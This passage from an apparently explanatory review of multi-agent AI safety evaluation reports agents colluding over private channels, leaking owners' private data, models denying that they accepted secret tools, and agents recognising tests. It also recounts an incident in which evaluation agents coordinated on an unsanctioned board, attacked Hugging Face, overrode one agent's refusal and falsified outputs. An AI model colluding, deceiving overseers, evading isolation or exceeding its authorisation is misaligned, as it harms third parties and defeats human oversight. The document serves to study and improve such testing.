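Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effects of the tools with four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. In Liar's Bar, the private channel reduced the colluders' challenge rate from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. The colluders revealed their cards in about 80% of their messages and agreed not to challenge each other in about 74%.

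The strategic hints are weaker evidence of the agents' own intentions than the plans agents wrote themselves when they had the channel. In Liar's Bar, the hints included an instruction not to challenge one's partner, so an agent that stopped challenging its partner may only have been following the hint.

The experimenters also measured how evenly the four players shared the rewards. On their scale, equal scores give 1, and two players splitting everything would give 0.5. The channel lowered this measure from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning and freezing others, perhaps because the alliance kept freezing them.

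These gains are much clearer than any in the nineteen-model test, probably because the incentives differ. Players in Liar's Bar are rivals, so a partner that never challenges them is valuable, while the agents in Colosseum had instructions to help the whole team. The results for small models don't show how well larger ones would use the same tools.

### Leaks in a simulated social network

Agents can also cause harm by leaking private information. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a discussion site for 2,533 agents, each with a private profile of an invented owner that had about 97 entries on subjects such as health, money and work. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies in 124 communities. A judging model compared each post or reply with the owner's profile and marked it as a leak if it revealed private information.

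About 2% of the posts and replies leaked information. The rate ranged from under 2% in some technical communities to over 16% in the community where agents introduced themselves. Names and other identifying details leaked most often, followed by information about work.

In a more controlled test, the researchers froze a copy of the site and let one agent at a time read and post on it, using seven models and ten profiles. In four fifths of the runs, they planted popular posts in which other agents casually discussed their owners. Half of the runs included an instruction to keep private information private.

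### Is the main comparison like for like?

Priyanshu and colleagues report that privacy violations across OpenAI models rose from 19.95% in single-turn tests to 45.30% on the social network. They conclude that tests of isolated models underestimate the risk, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

The 19.95% comes from CIMemories, a separate benchmark. The controlled test took its ten profiles from that benchmark, but its agents had different tasks, had up to 50 steps instead of one turn, and were usually shown planted posts encouraging them to share. Any of these changes could have raised the rate. The 45.30% seems to come from this controlled test, in which no other agent was active. In the simulation with thousands of live agents, the rate was about 2% of posts and replies.

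The unit of measurement can matter just as much. Suppose an agent leaks something in 2% of its posts and writes 30 posts. The chance that it leaks at least once is then

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 45\%$$

The same behaviour can therefore give a rate of 2% or 45%, depending on whether the tester counts posts or agents. Priyanshu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the two figures in their comparison, so readers cannot check whether the units match.

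A fair test would use the same models, profiles, task and scoring, and change only whether the agent can see other agents' posts. The researchers created five levels of planted posts but do not report the leak rate at each level. Those rates would have come closest to this comparison.

They also report that leak rates stayed above 37.8% with privacy instructions. The instruction reduced the number of leaking posts much more for GPT-5 (from 2,296 to 482) than for GPT-4o (from 2,624 to 2,102). If GPT-5 wrote equally many posts in both conditions, at most 21% of them could have leaked with the instruction, even if every post had leaked without it. The 37.8% figure is therefore probably an average across models.

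### Are leaks contagious?

In the live simulation, replies leaked private information 12.8% of the time when they followed a reply that leaked, and 1.6% of the time when they followed one that didn't. Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this eightfold difference as social contagion, but they also give a figure of 5.1 times without explaining the discrepancy.

Some of the difference would appear even if no agent influenced another, because leaks cluster in some communities. Suppose 5% of replies are in communities where 16% of replies leak, and the rest are in communities where 1% leak. Then 7.9% of replies that follow a leak would also leak, compared with 1.6% of replies that follow a clean one, almost a fivefold difference. To test for contagion, an experimenter would have to show agents the same thread with and without the leaking reply.

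The agents' instructions also included the owner's whole profile, although most of it was irrelevant to posting on a discussion site. A designer can prevent many such leaks by giving an agent only the information its task requires. This works even when the agent ignores a privacy instruction.

### What an audit has to record

Each of these tests would have been misleading with part of its record missing. An audit needs at least the following:

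| Record | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Messages, with who could read each one | A private agreement looks like coincidence, or a leak goes unnoticed |
| Actions and their combined result | A plan that nobody carried out looks like harm, or a flaw divided between two agents looks harmless |
| A reference run without the suspected cause | Ordinary mistakes look like collusion |

Agents' own reports cannot replace these records. Zeng and Rudzicz found that some newer models denied having accepted a secret tool when other players could see only their public report. The log should therefore include each offer, who accepted it and when the tool became active.

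One reference run is rarely enough, because LLM agents can make different choices each time. The effect that Nakamura and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 mini was so small compared with the variation between runs that an auditor would need about 75 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The two runs in each pair should start from the same tasks and differ only in the factor under test.

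A complete log also contains every secret the agents exchanged. This is harmless in a simulation with invented profiles, but an operator that records real conversations creates another place from which secrets can leak. The operator can reduce this risk by limiting access to the log and deleting it after the audit.

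## What simulated results can show about deployed systems

A developer who reads that a mechanism prevented collusion in a simulation might draw any of three conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The mechanism worked in these runs | Complete records, a sound score, and comparison runs without the mechanism |
| It would work in other runs of the same simulation | Enough independent runs, covering the range of situations the simulation can produce |
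| It would work in deployment | Reasons to expect similar agents, partners, incentives and channels, and checks against real use |

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a mechanism fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

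$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs this gives 0.0099, so a tester who saw no failures can rule out a failure rate above about 1% per run, but not a rate of 0.5%. Lowering this bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten approved actions, and calculates that ten trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

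A bound of 1% may also be too weak for the intended use. At that failure rate, a system that runs 1,000 times a day would fail about ten times a day. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tester chose the mechanism before seeing the results. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer therefore has to retest the chosen version on new runs, and do the same after every repair.

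Testers also want to know how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. They can estimate this roughly by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure each occurred once in 300 runs, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this probability that stay valid however long testing continues. It checks them by repeatedly sampling 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961, for which the true probability can be calculated. Such a bound applies to new sessions from the same collection, but not to sessions from a different group of users.

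### Runs that are less independent than they look

Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If all ten repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. For partial dependence, statisticians often use the approximation

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. Changing the random seed does little to help if the scenario determines most of the result.

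Interaction between agents further reduces the number of independent observations. If 300 agents share one simulated world, a false rumour or a trick can reach all of them, so the run counts as one observation rather than 300. Each additional observation requires a new group with no memory or shared files from earlier runs.

Agents built on the same model can also fail together without communicating, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out that such agents may use the same module to make decisions, so game theory's usual assumption that agents choose independently may not hold.

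This matters most when one agent checks another. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of security flaws. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a flaw is 1%. If they share a model and overlook the same flaws, it is 10%. *R-BED* recommends assuming that the joint failure rate equals the lower of the two agents' individual failure rates, here 10%, until someone has measured the overlap.

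Even thousands of independent runs describe only the simulation that produced them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates of agent risk and warns that these certificates depend on assumptions about transfer to deployment that audits do not test.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it would in deployment. It might also behave worse, because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

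Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each of 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model scored highest in each closed-source family.

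The questions prompted the models to think about testing, so these scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, not how often agents suspect one unprompted. The scores also depend partly on the transcripts chosen. Among real-use transcripts, differences between the models that wrote them accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and every judge found Claude's transcripts the most like real use.

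Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a sentence that announced an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models that received it. But an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a suspiciously tidy scenario, and most models showed little clear sign of awareness without it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. It also cites experiments that altered models' internal signals, with effects that varied in size and direction between models.

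When a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can be unusable even if nobody knows which way it was biased. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A tester can check whether agents behave differently because they recognise a test by running the same scenario with more and less realistic details. If failures increase with realism, the result from the less realistic version was probably too optimistic. If they do not, the agents may still have recognised both versions as tests. A bare payoff table is probably the easiest multi-agent format to recognise, and a sandbox filled with ordinary work the hardest.

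### Simulated people and unfamiliar partners

Many tests use language models to play the customers, colleagues or rivals that an agent would meet in deployment. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They had 451 people play the customers and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same service agent throughout.

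Their index averages six measures of similarity to human users, covering behaviour, task success and ratings of the service. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Within that average, DeepSeek scored 87.6 for its reactions to errors but only 45.1 for communication style. Simulated customers were generally too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than with people. More capable models were not necessarily better simulators. GPT-5 scored 72.4, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

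The human participants were paid to act out written instructions, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

The bias can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

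A simulated group can also match people on average while its members behave quite differently from individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports this kind of gap. The gap matters when testing a reputation system that excludes uncooperative members. If a group of ten cooperates 80% of the time because eight members always cooperate and two never do, excluding those two raises cooperation to 100%. If every member cooperates 80% of the time, excluding any two leaves the rate at 80%. A simulation that matches only the average could therefore mispredict the mechanism's effect.

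Small choices in the prompt can affect cooperation more than the mechanism does. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), two agents whose prompts described their characters in a fuller format cooperated 76 percentage points less often than two agents with plain descriptions. Moral language in the game's instructions increased cooperation. By comparison, no mechanism in CoopEval raised the average score by more than 73 points on a different scale, which runs from universal defection to universal cooperation. A tester who used only one prompt format could easily mistake the format's effect for a property of the agents.

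### Changed incentives, tools and models

Deployment also changes what agents can gain and what they can do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. Some models did worse under pressure from the target alone than when instructions explicitly demanded the outcome, which a test based on harmful orders would miss.

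The available tools can change the result just as much. In work by Hopman and colleagues (2026) that the same review cites, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. An agent could look safe in a simulation only because the simulation leaves out a tool the agent would need to cause harm. Similarly, an agent that is not capable enough to operate a payment system cannot misuse it, but a more capable successor might, so the rate of misuse measured for an old model is not an upper bound for a new one.

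Leaving out a channel has a similar effect on audits. In AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark with 1,000 scenarios, checking only the agents' final outputs missed 41.7% of the violations, many of which occurred in messages between agents.

Existing benchmarks cover few of these changes. All nine multi-agent benchmarks in the review use sandboxes and restricted tools, and six report safety without measuring usefulness. *SoK* adds that tests often keep the same members, routes and permissions for a whole run, while a deployed system may create new agents and redirect messages as it works. A protocol that tolerates one liar in four may then lose its guarantee, because an attacker who can create agents can add more liars.

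### When safety benchmarks disagree

If safety were one general property, models that did well on one benchmark would tend to do well on others. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* tested this with 12 models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure obedience to instructions hidden in data, and ODCV-Bench measures misconduct under pressure to meet targets. These are the unsafe rates for four of the models:

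| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured overall agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four random ones. It was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so there was no evidence of agreement.

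The result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears. Ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so it could not rank most of them. On AgentHarm, most models scored between 4% and 20% on only 50 samples, which are too few to rank such close scores reliably. The benchmarks also test three different risks, and a model can resist one while being vulnerable to another. AgentDojo's results were quite consistent across four of its workspaces, which suggests it measures something stable.

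None of the four benchmarks tests interaction between agents, so developers still need to test for the particular failure that could occur in their system, and they should report that result separately.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a basic assumption about channels proved wrong during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that about 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

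A test of truly isolated agents would have measured each agent's skill and willingness to break rules, but not the board's effect.

| What an isolated test can record | What communication changed |
|---|---|
| The skill of one agent | Agents combined discoveries and reached milestones that METR believes they could not have reached alone |
| A failed or crashed run | Some agents had risked their own tasks to gain information for others |
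| An agent's reluctance to exceed its task | One agent stopped because an action was unauthorised, then continued after another agent wrote its approval |
| The share of agents that misbehave separately | Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack |

The reluctant agent example comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Other agents refused and stayed out, so a tester sampling only a few runs could have reached almost any conclusion about how such agents respond to pressure from others.

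A test containing only solvable tasks could easily have missed the problem, because 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents also spent much of their effort trying to satisfy a check on their methods that they believed the scoring program performed, though OpenAI's version did not. Even false beliefs about a test can therefore shape agents' behaviour.

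The incident does not show how often customers' agents would act this way. The evaluation lacked several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own measurement, and it does not show how well the safeguards would work against a group that had already set up a board.

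The records also have limits. METR had to rely on AI agents to analyse most of the material and found errors in their work. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or outputs that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small trials. Auditors therefore need some records that the agents under test cannot alter.

Developers can directly test whether agents are isolated. They can place a harmless, unique phrase in one agent's workspace and search for it in the other agents' records. They can also compare agents that share a service with agents that each have their own copy of it. Agents with different tasks are probably communicating if they start to use the same information at the same time only when they share the service.

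### What simulation does well

A simulation can refute a safety claim much more easily than establish one. If a developer claims that a protocol prevents all collisions under stated conditions, one collision under those conditions disproves the claim. Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, 300 runs have only a 26% chance of revealing it. A tester can search more efficiently by starting every run from a dangerous state or planting a Byzantine agent in each one.

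Comparisons between mechanisms can also be useful when a simulation is somewhat unrealistic. If simulated customers are too cooperative, but equally so with and without a monitor, the difference between the two conditions may still be informative. *R-BED* suggests reporting such a difference cautiously, by comparing the upper bound on harm with the safeguard to the lower bound without it. In ORBIT's coding test, a monitor cut a compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12% over 50 tasks. The cautious comparison is about 58% without the monitor and 24% with it, which is still a large reduction.

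Testers can also provoke failures that would be too dangerous to provoke outside a simulation, but only if the simulation is isolated from real systems. The Hugging Face attack began in a test whose agents could reach real systems, so the test had some of the risks of a deployment.

### A staged path to deployment

Besides gradual exposure, Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with observations, comparisons against baselines and deliberate attempts to break the system. A developer could apply this advice in four stages.

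| Stage | What agents can affect | Evidence needed to continue | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented data and simulated partners | Less harm than the baseline without losing much useful work, across several models, partners and wordings | Any failure that contradicts the safety claim |
| Closed sandbox | Copies of real software | The mechanism survives lost messages and a Byzantine agent, and isolation holds | Any contact through an unplanned channel |
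| Shadow run | Nothing, because the system receives real inputs but does not carry out the agents' actions | Inputs and failure rates resemble those in the sandbox | A failure rate clearly above the earlier bound |
| Limited deployment | A few reversible actions | Enough independent runs to support the required bound | Irreversible harm, unexplained gaps in the records, or a shutdown control that does not work |

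A shadow run tests agents on real inputs without carrying out their actions, so people and other agents cannot react to those actions. It therefore provides little evidence about long exchanges, which the developer can observe only in a limited deployment.

Human approval makes the start of that deployment safer, but as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes, the developer then learns the failure rate with review and needs the rate without it. One solution is to record what each agent proposes before the reviewer intervenes and count every harmful proposal as a failure. When approval ends, the developer should again begin with few actions, because agents may behave differently once nobody is checking them.

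If a system's model, tools, partners or permissions change, the developer should repeat the evaluation from the earliest stage whose results the change could affect. After replacing one agent's model, for example, the developer would have to repeat the simulation with the new group.

Stopping rules also need someone with the authority and information to apply them. One team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, false alarms will interrupt harmless work, so a developer should measure how often that happens while the agents are still in the sandbox.
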